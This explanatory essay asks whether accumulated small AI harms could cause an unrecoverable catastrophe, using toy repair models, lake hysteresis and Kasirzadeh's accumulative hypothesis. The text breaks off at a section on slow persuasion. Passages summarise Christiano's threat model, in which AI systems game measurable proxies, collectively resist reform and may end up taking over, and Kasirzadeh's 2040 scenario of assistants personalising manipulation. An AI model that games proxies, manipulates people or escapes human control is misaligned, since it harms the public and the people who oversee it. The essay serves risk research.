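# Can Many Small AI Harms Add Up to an Unrecoverable Catastrophe?

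## What does it mean for small harms to add up to a catastrophe?

So far, most harms from artificial intelligence (AI) have been limited. For example, a criminal clones someone's voice and empties one bank account, or an official approves an AI system's recommendation without reading it and one family loses a benefit for a few months. Researchers who write about AI catastrophes have mostly focused on a single enormous event that kills a large part of humanity or takes control of the world out of human hands. A smaller group has asked whether limited harms could accumulate to a comparable end without any single event that people would call a catastrophe.

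A catastrophe can happen suddenly or build up from many small harms. Suppose attackers use an AI system to break into a utility's network and cut power to a whole country. Everyone knows when it happened, engineers know roughly what to fix, and hospitals can count the dead. Now suppose that ten thousand small events happen over several years instead. A forged clip decides a custody hearing. A burglar escapes conviction because the defence calls a genuine clip a fake. Most of the other events never reach the news. Eventually judges stop giving weight to video at all, and nobody can identify the day that happened or the clip that caused it.

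How bad the courts' loss is depends on what else had come to depend on video and whether anything can replace it. The loss may not be the worse of the two, or even a catastrophe, since courts decided cases for centuries before cameras existed.

### The basic terms

A *bounded harm* is a harm whose size is limited enough for those affected to absorb it and carry on, such as a stolen car. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) uses the same example to illustrate an endurable risk, one that people can recover from or find ways of coping with, though endurable does not mean acceptable. Whether a harm is bounded depends on who is affected. A fatal crash is bounded for the driver's country but not for the driver.

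The *stock of damage* is all the damage done so far minus everything repaired. *Repair* is anything that reduces the stock. For potholes it means filling them, and for other kinds of damage it might mean retraining, a correction, compensation, a new rule or a better tool. Suppose a town starts the year with 500 potholes. Frost opens 300 more and the road crew fills 200, so the town ends the year with 600. The stock can keep growing even when there is less new damage each year. If the next winter is milder and opens only 250 potholes, and the crew again fills 200, the town ends that year with 650.

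A *threshold* is a level of damage beyond which a system moves to a different state by itself. A chair tipped back slightly drops onto four legs again when released, but past a certain angle it falls over without any further push. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the example of banking. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. Until reserves fell low enough, an overstretched bank could borrow from another, so the system still withstood shocks. Individual bank failures therefore gave regulators no reason to tighten the rules. A period without a crisis is weak evidence of safety, because the system may only be below its threshold.

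An *unrecoverable condition* is a state from which no realistic effort by those affected would restore what they have lost. A family recipe is lost in this way if a grandmother dies without writing it down and nobody in the family ever watched her make it. In a 2019 talk, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, described the same condition at the scale of civilisation: a ruined or permanently tyrannised world with "no way back". The definition depends largely on what counts as "realistic", and no one has a sharp test for that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines recovery as regaining enough capacity for a viable human future, even if today's institutions or technologies don't return. By that standard, a legal system that gave up on video but found another sound way of establishing facts would have recovered.

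### Three different claims

The claim that small harms add up can mean that the total is large, that the total has changed the state of some system, or that nobody can undo the change. Writers often switch between these meanings without saying so.

On the question of size, Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* starts from a train accident at Kaprun in Austria that killed 155 people. The country observed two days of mourning, and the regional governor called the accident a catastrophe. Had the same 155 people died in a hundred road accidents over four months, hardly anyone would have used that word. Stefánsson applies three definitions of catastrophe from the literature to this comparison, and the results conflict.

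For the jurist Richard Posner, a catastrophe must be "so great and sudden" that it seems discontinuous with what came before, which rules out slow accumulation by definition. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney compares risks that each carry some probability of a given number of deaths. If two risks have the same expected toll, the one that could kill more people is more catastrophic. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is therefore more catastrophic than one certain death, though the expected toll is one in both cases. Keeney's measure depends on how concentrated the deaths are, so it treats scattered harms as the less catastrophic kind, however many there are.

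The philosopher Martin Peterson calls an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below some fixed level. Whether small harms add up to a catastrophe then depends on what counts as one outcome. If a higher speed limit caused the 155 road deaths, it seems natural to treat them as a single outcome of one decision, and perhaps a catastrophic one. If the deaths are unconnected, they look like many separate outcomes, each with a value well above that level.

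Vredenburgh finds the same difficulty in decisions about AI. Each choice to deploy another system adds very little risk, but together the choices may add a great deal. A regulator applying a precautionary rule can therefore favor going ahead when assessing one choice but holding back when assessing all of them, and the rule does not specify whether to assess them separately or together.

So claims about the size of the total harm depend partly on how the harms are counted. They also establish less than people tend to assume, because a terrible total can leave a society's institutions intact. A country can lose hundreds of people a year on its roads for decades and still have the same courts, hospitals and parliament.

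Saying that a system has changed state is a different claim, which we can roughly check by imagining that the small harms stop and asking whether the system would recover on its own. If every forger quit tomorrow and judges still refused video evidence for years, the courts would have changed state. But if trust returned within a few months, the forgeries would only have strained a system that was still basically intact.

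Irreversibility is a stricter condition still. A chair that has tipped over does not right itself, but anyone can pick it up. A change is irreversible only if deliberate effort can't undo it either, and only an irreversible loss is an unrecoverable catastrophe. This standard excludes even some terrible events. Bostrom counts a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as an endurable risk for humanity as a whole, because humanity could eventually recover, but he insists that it would be extremely horrible and that many individuals and persecuted groups would never recover.

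Each claim needs its own evidence, as Sienicki and Sienicki argue about AI catastrophe in general. They separate the initial failure, its spread, the failure of whatever should have stopped it, and the loss of realistic options for recovery, and warn that support for one step does not automatically support the whole path. A count of AI frauds, however high, is evidence about the size of the harm. It provides very little evidence about whether courts or banks have changed state, and none about whether they could change back.

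### Where the damage lies

The harms that matter most for the second and third claims are *structural*, meaning that they damage institutions, habits and shared knowledge in ways that a list of victims does not show. Suppose voice-cloning scams become common enough that people stop answering calls from numbers they do not recognise. Even if banks refund everyone who lost money, people will still not pick up the phone, and a hospital will have trouble reaching a patient about a test result.

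"Structural" has another meaning in writing on AI risk. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) objects to the usual division of risks into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Both categories describe the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want analysts to also examine the incentives and surroundings that made that step likely. They compare this to explaining an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. As a working test, they treat a cause as structural if changing one person's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same.

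One of their examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched it off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the programme.

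That crash had structural causes, but its damage was the death of an identifiable person. With the forged clips, individual forgers cause the harm, which makes it misuse, but the lasting damage is to how courts work. Structural causes and structural damage can therefore occur separately, and whether harms accumulate depends mainly on the damage. The term "structural" is imprecise even when applied to causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later commentary on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, notes that a category of structural risks would have vague boundaries.

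### How the idea developed

The idea that humanity might fail slowly predates current AI. In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He sorted such risks by how they unfold, distinguishing "bangs", which are relatively sudden disasters, from "whimpers", which lead "gradually but irrevocably" to the loss of what people value. He remarked that one kind of whimper, in which evolutionary competition erodes human values, might be impossible to halt once it had begun, so the only workable defence could be to prevent it from starting.

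Bostrom's "whimpers" are a less direct precursor to the idea of accumulating harms than the name suggests. He defined them only for a "posthuman" civilisation, one whose technology has already taken it far beyond present human capacities. A society like today's that got permanently stuck would instead count as a "crunch", which he thought much less probable than a bang. He also left the build-up of air pollution and the loss of biodiversity off his list of bangs because he thought them too unlikely to end in a terminal global disaster.

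Ord put more emphasis on suddenness, at least in writing. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes him as reserving the word catastrophe, in 2020, for "a single decisive event", not for a set of events that are bad when added together. Kasirzadeh treats this view as typical of the field and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions weaken a society until a modest trigger causes it to collapse permanently.

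Ord's position is more complicated than that one sentence suggests. The same year, as Kasirzadeh notes, he described climate change as the aggregation of small effects from everyone's choices. Aird's *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* (2020) cites Ord's discussion of climate to show that the term can also cover "slower moving" catastrophes. These views are consistent if the decisive event is the moment when recovery becomes impossible. A long accumulation can contain such a moment, and the people living through it might not notice. The definition excludes a series of bad events with no such moment, which seems right, because calling that series a catastrophe is again a claim about size. There are other definitions too, and Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* compares approaches based on extinction, lost value and lost potential.

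The account closest to this question is *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). Paul Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He described what he thought would happen if that work failed, beginning with a slow kind of failure. Machine learning is very good at goals that people can measure over short periods, because a system can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score well. It helps much less with goals that are hard to measure. A police force can use it to reduce *reported* crime more easily than to prevent crime, and a company can use it to raise profit more easily than to serve its customers.

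For a while people notice the gap and patch the measures. As the systems grow more complex, the patching becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people hand that over to trial and error as well. Eventually millions of systems, each pursuing some simple target, together resist any large attempt at reform. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People do get richer for a time, and informed observers disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong, so there may be no point at which everyone recognises the failure. People lose influence over where their society is going, a theme that later writers took up as *gradual disempowerment*.

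Christiano added a second part with a sudden ending, in which automated systems fail one after another during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. Even this ending depends on earlier accumulation. The failures are fatal because society has by then come to rely on automation too heavily to recover from losing it. He also pointed out that if people promptly fix every small failure, they may never experience the medium-sized one that would have alarmed them into action.

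Christiano qualified the account in comments under the post, saying that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also conceded that the slow part might last only on the order of a year before machines took over outright. "Gradual" in this literature means that the loss comes in many steps, which may not leave decades in which to respond.

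Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, doubted in the same discussion that the halfway condition could last. He argued that if people still had fairly well-aligned AI systems, they would immediately use them to build better ones and to reverse most of the earlier damage, such as the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks. If they could no longer reverse the damage, the result would be a near-total loss of control. Christiano's later remarks suggest why he thought reversal could fail. On AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, he compared widespread delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. Eventually, he said, nobody can roll it back, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the machines, does not want it rolled back.

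Shulman and Christiano agree on what would make the loss permanent. They differ on how long people would keep the means of repair, which is one of three questions to ask about any proposed accumulation. Does the damage persist after the event that caused it? Does it weaken the people and institutions that would have to repair it? Could those affected reverse it with a serious effort? If the damage fades quickly, the total stays small unless new harm arrives faster than the old harm fades. If it persists but leaves the capacity for repair intact, people can still reduce the total, though it takes effort. Damage that persists and also weakens that capacity is more dangerous, but as long as a serious effort could still reverse it, the result is a long bad period and not yet an unrecoverable one.

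## Under what conditions do bounded harms add up without limit?

Whether small harms add up depends less on how small they are than on how much damage people repair in the meantime. The yearly arithmetic for any stock of damage, S, is the same as for the potholes, with new damage as the inflow:

change in S = inflow − repair

When inflow equals repair, the stock of harm, S, stays constant. When inflow exceeds repair at every level of S, the stock keeps growing. The size of a single harm affects the stock only through the inflow, so the total can grow without limit even if each harm is bounded.

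Whether bounded harms add up without limit depends heavily on repair. In an imaginary benefits office, an AI system decides claims, and each wrong decision adds 0.1 units of damage until someone corrects it. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real harm.

### Repair that grows with the damage

Suppose the system makes 100 wrong decisions a year, which add 10 units of damage, and each year staff repair 20% of the damage outstanding at the start of that year. In the first year they have nothing to repair, so the outstanding damage, S, reaches 10. In the second they repair 2 units and S reaches 18, and in the third it reaches 24.4. Growth slows because the amount repaired rises with S. At S = 50, staff repair 10 units a year, as much as the errors add, so S stays at 50 however long the errors continue.

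Damage levels off at the inflow divided by the repair rate, here 10 divided by 0.2, or 50. A 20% repair rate means damage lasts five years on average, so 10 new units a year build up to 50. If damage lasted 20 years on average, the same inflow would build up to 200. If nobody repaired it, any steady inflow would add up without limit.

### Repair with a ceiling

Now suppose the office has enough staff to correct only 80 decisions a year, or 8 units. This limit has no effect until S reaches 40, because 20% of a smaller stock is less than 8. After that, 10 units arrive each year, staff repair 8, and the stock grows by 2 for as long as the errors continue.

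After ten years the two offices have almost the same stock, 44.6 units and 45.6 units. After fifty years the first has 50 units and the second has about 126. Ten years of records would therefore barely distinguish a stock that is levelling off from one that will never stop growing.

A small change in the number of errors can also decide the outcome. The backlog settles just below 40 with 79 wrong decisions a year but grows forever with 81. In principle, the office can easily reverse this growth by hiring more staff, or by making fewer errors and waiting, though the wait may be long. If, after fifty years, errors fell to 70 a year, the backlog would shrink by only 1 unit a year and take more than eighty years to return to 40.

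### Damage that weakens repair

The worst case is when the damage makes repair harder. Suppose the errors get into the office's files, and staff correct a wrong file by checking it against sound ones. S is now the percentage of files that are wrong, so it cannot go above 100. The office has 1,000 files, so each wrong file adds 0.1 to S.

To repair anything, staff need wrong files to find and sound files to check them against. A simple formula that includes both is:

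repair = 0.4 × S × (1 − S/100)

Repair is zero when either none or all of the files are wrong. It peaks at S = 50, where staff repair 10 units a year.

If the AI system spoils 90 files a year, S rises from zero and settles near 34. A second balance point, near 66, is unstable. S drifts back down to 34 if it is just below that point, but if it is just above, staff repair fewer files than the system spoils. That leaves them fewer sound files to work with the next year, and S climbs to 100.

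If the number of spoiled files rises from 90 to 110 a year, with each incident no larger than before, the inflow rises to 11 units a year, while repair never exceeds 10. S therefore never levels off, and it reaches 100 in about 40 years.

| Stock of damage after | 20% repaired, 100 incidents a year | At most 8 repaired, 100 incidents a year | Damage weakens repair, 90 incidents a year | Damage weakens repair, 110 incidents a year |
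|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 45 | 46 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 years | 49 | 66 | 33 | 51 |
| 30 years | 50 | 86 | 34 | 63 |
| 40 years | 50 | 106 | 34 | 100 |

By year 20 in the last column, repair has just peaked and will only get weaker. Yet an official would reasonably conclude that the problem was levelling off, because S grew by 11 in the first year but grows by only about 1 a year near S = 50. This is one reason why warning signs before a threshold are hard to read. The closer the inflow is to the most that staff can repair, the longer the slowdown lasts. At 101 spoiled files a year, S takes roughly 150 years to reach 100.

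### Why going back is harder

Suppose the office notices the problem at S = 90 and cuts errors from 110 a year to 90, a rate it could once sustain indefinitely. The files still get worse, because at S = 90 staff repair only 3.6 units a year while 9 arrive. The files improve only if errors fall below 36 a year. At 30 a year, S takes eleven years to fall below the unstable balance near 66, and only then can the office tolerate 90 errors a year again.

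This property is called *hysteresis*, which means that undoing a change requires going back well past the point at which it happened. At S = 100 the office has no sound files left to check against, so even stopping all errors would repair nothing. The office would need a source from outside, such as paper copies in another building.

Ecologists have studied the same pattern in lakes. Farms and towns release phosphorus, which feeds algae. The water may stay clear for years, partly because plants on the lake bed hold the sediment down and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae. Past some level of phosphorus, the water turns murky and the plants that helped keep it clear die for lack of light. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, modeled this process and divided polluted lakes into three types by how they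 respond when people cut the phosphorus. Reversible lakes recover at once and in proportion to the cut. Hysteretic lakes recover only after an extreme cut that lasts for some time, and irreversible lakes need some other intervention as well. In the imaginary office, S = 90 is like a hysteretic lake and S = 100 is like an irreversible one.

The likeness is also mathematical. In *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001) give a minimal model for such systems:

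rate of change of x = a − bx + r f(x)

For a lake, x is the nutrients in the algae that cloud the water, a is the inflow of nutrients, b is the rate at which the lake loses them, and r f(x) is the amount it recycles internally, such as from its sediment. Without recycling, x has a single balance at a/b, just as the first office's balance was 10 divided by 0.2. Multiplying out the repair formula for the files gives inflow − 0.4S + 0.004S², where the last term plays the same role as recycling. Damage that hinders repair therefore affects the total in the same way as damage that creates more damage.

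The two models differ when damage is high. In Scheffer's example, recycling levels off once the lake is very polluted, so the lake settles into a second stable state, and there is one fixed level of inflow at which it will clear again. In the office, nothing levels off before the last file that is still sound is gone, so the longer people wait, the further they have to cut.

A feedback of this kind can produce two stable states only if it is strong enough. In the lake model, there must be some pollution level at which one extra unit increases recycling by more than it increases removal. If the feedback is weaker, the lake gets dirtier but still settles at only one pollution level for each rate of inflow, and it recovers when the inflow falls. So finding that some AI harm makes its own repair a bit harder isn't enough to show that there are two stable states.

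### How good is the evidence from lakes?

Some lakes seem to behave this way. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost most of its underwater vegetation around 1970 as phosphorus rose. The plants returned in the 1990s, after a long reduction in phosphorus, and Scheffer and colleagues report that clear water generally returns only at nutrient levels much lower than the level at which the plants collapsed. At Shagawa Lake in Minnesota, a new treatment plant cut the phosphorus entering from outside by 80% in 1973. According to the Resilience Alliance, a research network, the lake was still starved of oxygen in 1981 because its sediment was releasing phosphorus that had built up earlier.

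Slow recovery of this sort shows that accumulated damage can persist, but it doesn't prove that there are two stable states, and the wider evidence for them is weaker than the theory's popularity suggests. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, used data on 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. They first simulated lakes with and without two stable states to see how the data would differ. The real data matched the simulations without two stable states. Nutrients and algae were only loosely related in any single year, but over five-year averages, nutrients explained more than 80% of the variation in algae, and the relationship was roughly linear.

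The five-year result uses data from only 99 of the lakes, and a pattern across many lakes does not rule out hysteresis in a particular one. Still, shallow lakes are the standard example of abrupt shifts, with decades of measurements and a well-understood mechanism. If researchers still disagree about lakes, nobody should be confident that courts or professions have such thresholds.

The lake models are more useful for making decisions. Carpenter and his co-authors looked for the phosphorus inflow with the greatest net benefit, counting farm profits and the value of clean water. The best inflow was usually lower once they allowed for uncertain weather, delays in carrying out policy or imperfect knowledge of the lake, so a manager who plans for average conditions will tend to allow too much pollution.

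Even an ideal manager might accept a dangerous level of pollution. In *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management*, Carpenter, Brock and Hanson (1999) imagined a manager who knows everything about a lake except the size of next year's random inflow. This manager would let 55% of farms use phosphorus-intensive methods, down from 77% if the randomness were ignored. But the clean lake's margin of safety shrinks sharply above 35%, so at 55% a bad year will sometimes push the lake into its polluted state. The manager accepts this risk because the extra farming is worth more, on average, than the occasional disaster costs. Carpenter, Brock and Hanson caution that this is a single numerical example and that their models illustrate patterns rather than make predictions.

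### Sudden shocks and uneven harm

A single shock can also tip a system that has an unstable balance. With 90 errors a year, the office's files settle at 34 units of damage and the unstable balance is at 66, so a sudden loss of about 32 units would tip them. With 99 errors a year, the two balances are at 45 and 55, and a loss of just over 10 units is enough. The nine extra errors a year raise the visible damage by about a third, but they reduce the largest shock the office can survive by about two-thirds.

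Scheffer and colleagues call this margin *resilience*, and note that people tend to pay attention to the shock and overlook the loss of resilience before it. At Lake Apopka in Florida, gradual changes in the surrounding farmland had made the lake more vulnerable to pollution. In 1947 a hurricane wiped out its water plants and probably triggered the collapse in water quality. A healthier lake might have survived the hurricane. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis has the same structure, with AI harms in place of the farmland changes.

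Whether a system survives can also depend on how harm is spread over the year, not just on the yearly total. *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* (Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues, 2018) models systems that suffer repeated, separate harms and partly recover in between. In one example, a fishery has 100,000 tonnes of fish, and the stock dies out if it ever falls below 20,000. If the fleet takes 12,000 tonnes every three months, the stock settles into a cycle between about 73,000 and 85,000 tonnes. If it takes 40,000 tonnes every ten months, the stock collapses, even though the average catch is 48,000 tonnes a year in both cases.

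An undisturbed fishery could also survive a sudden loss of almost 80,000 tonnes. Meyer and colleagues find that when the quarterly catch continues, an extra loss of about 35,000 tonnes is fatal, even though it leaves more than twice as many fish as the original threshold. A society facing steady small harms might likewise fail under a shock that it could easily have absorbed without them. So if real harms come in bursts, the office example probably understates the risk by assuming a smooth inflow.

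### When one system repairs another

So far we have assumed that each system repairs itself. But real institutions rely on each other, and damage in one can reduce repair in another, which is called *coupling*.

Suppose the benefits office checks its files partly against the tax office's records. It takes in 90 new errors a year, and the share of its files that are wrong has settled at 34%. Then the tax office's records deteriorate, which cuts the benefits office's capacity for repair by 20%. It can now fix at most 80 errors a year, while 90 keep arriving. Over about 35 years, its files go from 34% wrong to 100% wrong, even though new errors arrive at the same rate as before. Any cut in repair capacity of more than 10% would have been enough. Someone who studied only the benefits office would find the usual number of new errors each year and might struggle to explain what went wrong.

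Two systems that would each be safe alone can both fail if damage in each one slows repair in the other, even slightly. Suppose both offices have 1,000 files, 90 new errors a year and the same repair formula, and every 10 damaged files in one office reduce repair in the other by a quarter of one percent. When the two are equally damaged, each can repair at most about 88 errors a year, just under the 90 that arrive. Even if every file is correct at the start, both offices slowly lose all their files.

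*Coupled catastrophes* (Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza, 2014) studies this more generally, using systems that can each jump between two states. When one system jumps, it moves the tipping point of any system that depends on it. If the second system is close enough to its own tipping point, it jumps too. Otherwise it only ends up closer to tipping. A jump can also skip a system. The first may disturb the second too little to tip it, but enough for the second to tip a fragile third. In network models, coupling also makes systems more vulnerable to random failures (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*).

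But coupling can also help. In the model by Brummitt and colleagues, a system that has not yet jumped helps keep the system that depends on it from jumping. The tax office's records protected the benefits office in this way until they deteriorated. More connections can therefore make a society safer or more fragile, depending on the condition of the systems being connected.

The evidence for such cascades in real societies is only suggestive. Brummitt and colleagues compared their model with the Arab Spring, the protests that broke out in one Arab country after another from December 2010. Using Facebook links and shared borders as measures of influence, they found that protests tended to spread locally but also seemed to skip over some countries. That pattern fits the model, but it could also have arisen if countries had reacted separately to the same news.

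### Do real harms behave like this?

The algebra shows that small harms can destroy a system under certain conditions. Whether any actual harms from AI meet those conditions is an empirical question that depends on facts such as how much people can repair in a year. Kasirzadeh describes the accumulative hypothesis in terms of feedback, thresholds and linked systems, but leaves estimating the critical threshold to other work. Without some estimate of it, nobody can tell whether today's harms are closer to 90 a year or 110.

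A single S for a whole society is a metaphor, because different kinds of damage have no clear common unit. We can count spoiled files, but we can't add lost trust in video to lost surgical skill. The model makes more sense for one institution and one kind of damage at a time.

Large systems may also have no single threshold. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder et al., 2026) reviews research on abrupt change from physics to sociology, including models of materials made of many fibres. When all the fibres are equally strong, the first few breaks can break the whole bundle at once. When their strengths vary widely, stronger fibres take over the load from weaker ones and the damage builds up gradually. A country's courts, schools and newspapers also vary widely, so a slow and uneven decline may be more likely than a sudden collapse. That would give people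 more time to respond, but it might also make the problem harder to notice.

Thresholds in human systems can also move. The term "tipping point" was first used for American neighbourhoods where white residents left once the share of Black residents passed some level. Krueger and colleagues recount that early studies found no universal tipping point, and later ones found that it varied between cities and changed over time along with racial attitudes. They conclude that one model's results can't be applied to another system without checking that the model's assumptions hold there.

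The most important assumption to check is probably that the repair formula never changes, as in the office. People who see damage mounting may hire more staff, invent better tools or ban its cause, so that the capacity for repair rises with the damage. That would defeat the argument for unlimited growth if they act early enough. In simulations by Carpenter, Brock and Hanson, farmers and officials respond to pollution, but the lake still turns foul from time to time because phosphorus collects in the sediment while the water looks clean. People then cut pollution sharply and the lake eventually recovers, so even a system that tips repeatedly need not be lost for good.

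## Could accumulated AI harms make a society collapse?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that accumulated AI harms could make a society collapse. Researchers usually discuss existential risks separately from social risks such as biased decisions, disinformation and loss of privacy. As an example, she cites a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said his worries differed from those of the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks people who divide the subject this way overlook how social risks could grow into existential ones.

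Her accumulative hypothesis is that small disruptions weaken a society until a trigger causes permanent collapse. She expects the society to partly recover along the way but still become more fragile overall.

She takes four stages from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A *perturbation* starts the process, and its effects *propagate* to whatever depends on the part that failed. The effects then *compound*, and eventually the whole system may cross a threshold and *transition* to a different state.

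Suppose a fault in a bank's AI model makes small shops look like bad borrowers. This perturbation propagates when other lenders buy the bank's credit scores. It compounds when shops that can't borrow close, because the closures enter the data as further evidence that small shops are bad borrowers. The transition comes when a town centre has so few shops left that customers stop visiting. After that, the remaining shops will close even if the bank corrects its model.

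Kasirzadeh sees three differences between this process and a decisive catastrophe: where the trouble starts, how it spreads and how it develops. In the standard example of a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's factories and power stations to make more paperclips. The trouble starts with that one system, which can reach almost every part of society, and each resource it takes makes it harder to stop. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems each do some local damage. The damage spreads only where the affected parts of society connect, and it builds up slowly as disruptions interact and society becomes less able to repair itself, like the office that ran out of sound files.

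### The 2040 scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, when people rely on AI assistants for advice and company, and household objects such as mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. Forged media and personalised propaganda have made reasoned public debate nearly impossible, and people struggle to tell a friend's message from a fake. AI assistants adapt their manipulation to each person, and anyone they have influenced once is easier to influence again. Criminals hack household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens.

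Both democracies and dictatorships watch their citizens constantly, so people trust their governments less and censor themselves. AI profiling also leads to discrimination. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and rival blocs led by the United States and China have split the world economy.

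Civilisation survives all this until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose power. Already unstable financial markets crash, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order easily. AI systems that used to make minor errors now make serious ones, including in hospitals and communications networks. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

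Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. Some of the accumulating harms she describes would also be disasters by themselves, such as a society losing 40% of its jobs in fifteen years or terrorists becoming able to make new pathogens. Her scenario is therefore little help in judging whether harms as small as a forged clip in a custody hearing could lead to collapse.

### Is the trigger itself the catastrophe?

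Kasirzadeh writes in her introduction that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a society that has become fragile. The attack in the scenario is much larger than that. It cuts power to billions of people, which would be one of the worst disasters in history even if it hit a healthy society. Accumulation in the scenario therefore mostly explains why society fails to recover, and much less why the disaster happens.

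Accumulated harms partly explain the attack. Kasirzadeh calls it the culmination of growing threats to digital security, and the insecure household devices may have made it easier. But the loss of jobs, privacy and trust did not give anyone the means to cut power across three continents.

There is a simple way to separate the two roles. Sienicki and Sienicki write the risk of a permanent loss that comes through a catastrophe as a product:

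risk = chance of the catastrophe × chance of never recovering from it

Suppose the chance of such an attack is 10%, and a healthy society would fail to recover from one attack in a thousand. The risk of an unrecoverable collapse is then 0.01%. If accumulated damage raises the chance of failing to recover to one in twenty, the risk becomes 0.5%, which is fifty times higher, even though the attack is no more likely. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that accumulation could matter enormously even if the trigger is a huge event. Halving the chance of an attack would still reduce the risk by as much as halving the chance of failing to recover from one. Someone who accepts Kasirzadeh's scenario therefore has a strong reason to protect power grids, which people worried about sudden catastrophes would also recommend.

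The scenario would be more distinctive if a modest shock could trigger the collapse. In the benefits office, a few more errors a year greatly reduced the shock that its files could survive, and a society close enough to its threshold might likewise collapse after one regional blackout. But regional blackouts, bank failures and bad harvests are common. Each one that a country gets through is some evidence that it still has a margin, though not that the margin will last. A society that modest shocks could destroy would probably not survive for long, and it might have several narrow escapes first. This version is therefore easier to test than the one with a huge attack, and nothing so far suggests that AI has brought any country that close to collapse.

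Other writers use "accumulative" for risks that don't need a trigger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates accumulative risks to society from decisive ones, and its accumulative risks are conditions such as mass unemployment, concentrated power and "enfeeblement". Sienicki and Sienicki add a term to their calculation for permanent losses that occur without a catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of human influence. The formula above does not include those losses.

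### Two objections

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected than any past civilisation, so a collapse could spread worldwide, which earlier ones did not. COVID-19, for example, began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere.

Her reply is right about how far failures can spread, but the objection is about how long they last. The world economy shrank in 2020 and grew again the following year. Kasirzadeh also cites research on the 2003 blackouts in North America and Europe to show that one failure can cascade through a grid, but engineers restored the power within days. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, anyone who calls a loss irreversible has to explain what would eliminate the realistic ways of recovering, not just point out that a society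 hasn't recovered by some date. Kasirzadeh doesn't give this explanation, and she concludes only that recovery would be "extremely challenging" and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility.

A better reply might be that interconnected regions could all collapse at once, leaving nobody outside to help. When past civilisations collapsed, people elsewhere usually still had crops, tools and books. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a society can keep its equipment and expertise but lose the ability to organise them. Engineers might know how to restart a power station but have no working phones and no agreement on whose orders to follow.

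These are good reasons to expect a slow recovery, but they don't show that recovery would never come, because survivors could rebuild cooperation in one town or region and then extend it. A permanent loss would need a further cause, such as the disappearance of essential knowledge or a regime that nobody could remove. Kasirzadeh mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that need not be existential, and her arguments support that version much better.

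She also considers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful, because nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. She replies that the complexity is an advantage, because people can use a model that includes the connections to decide what to monitor, while the simpler paperclip story leaves out how AI actually affects society. She calls for simulations and for systems to warn of approaching thresholds.

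This answers only half the objection. A model can include every important connection and still be useless if any observation would fit it. Ten years without a collapse could mean that society is resilient, or that damage is building up unseen. Kasirzadeh acknowledges in a footnote that researchers don't yet know how the different feedbacks interact or which signals would show that a threshold was near. The choice of feedbacks also matters. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kasirzadeh's all reinforce the risk.

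Researchers can make more progress by testing one link at a time. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) recommends this for everyday chatbot use. Its example is someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Over months, the person may find it harder to consider any other explanation, and checking the answers one by one would not reveal the problem because each may be sympathetic and reasonable.

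But a person who becomes lonelier while using an assistant may have started using it because they were already lonely. Li and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the harmful outcome, measure it repeatedly and make suitable comparisons. They also point out that counting bad answers isn't enough to measure accumulation, because the order of the answers matters and a later answer can correct an earlier one.

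### A test of slow persuasion

If each successful manipulation makes the next one easier, as Kasirzadeh describes, then a chatbot that keeps arguing for a view should have a growing effect. Researchers can test this.

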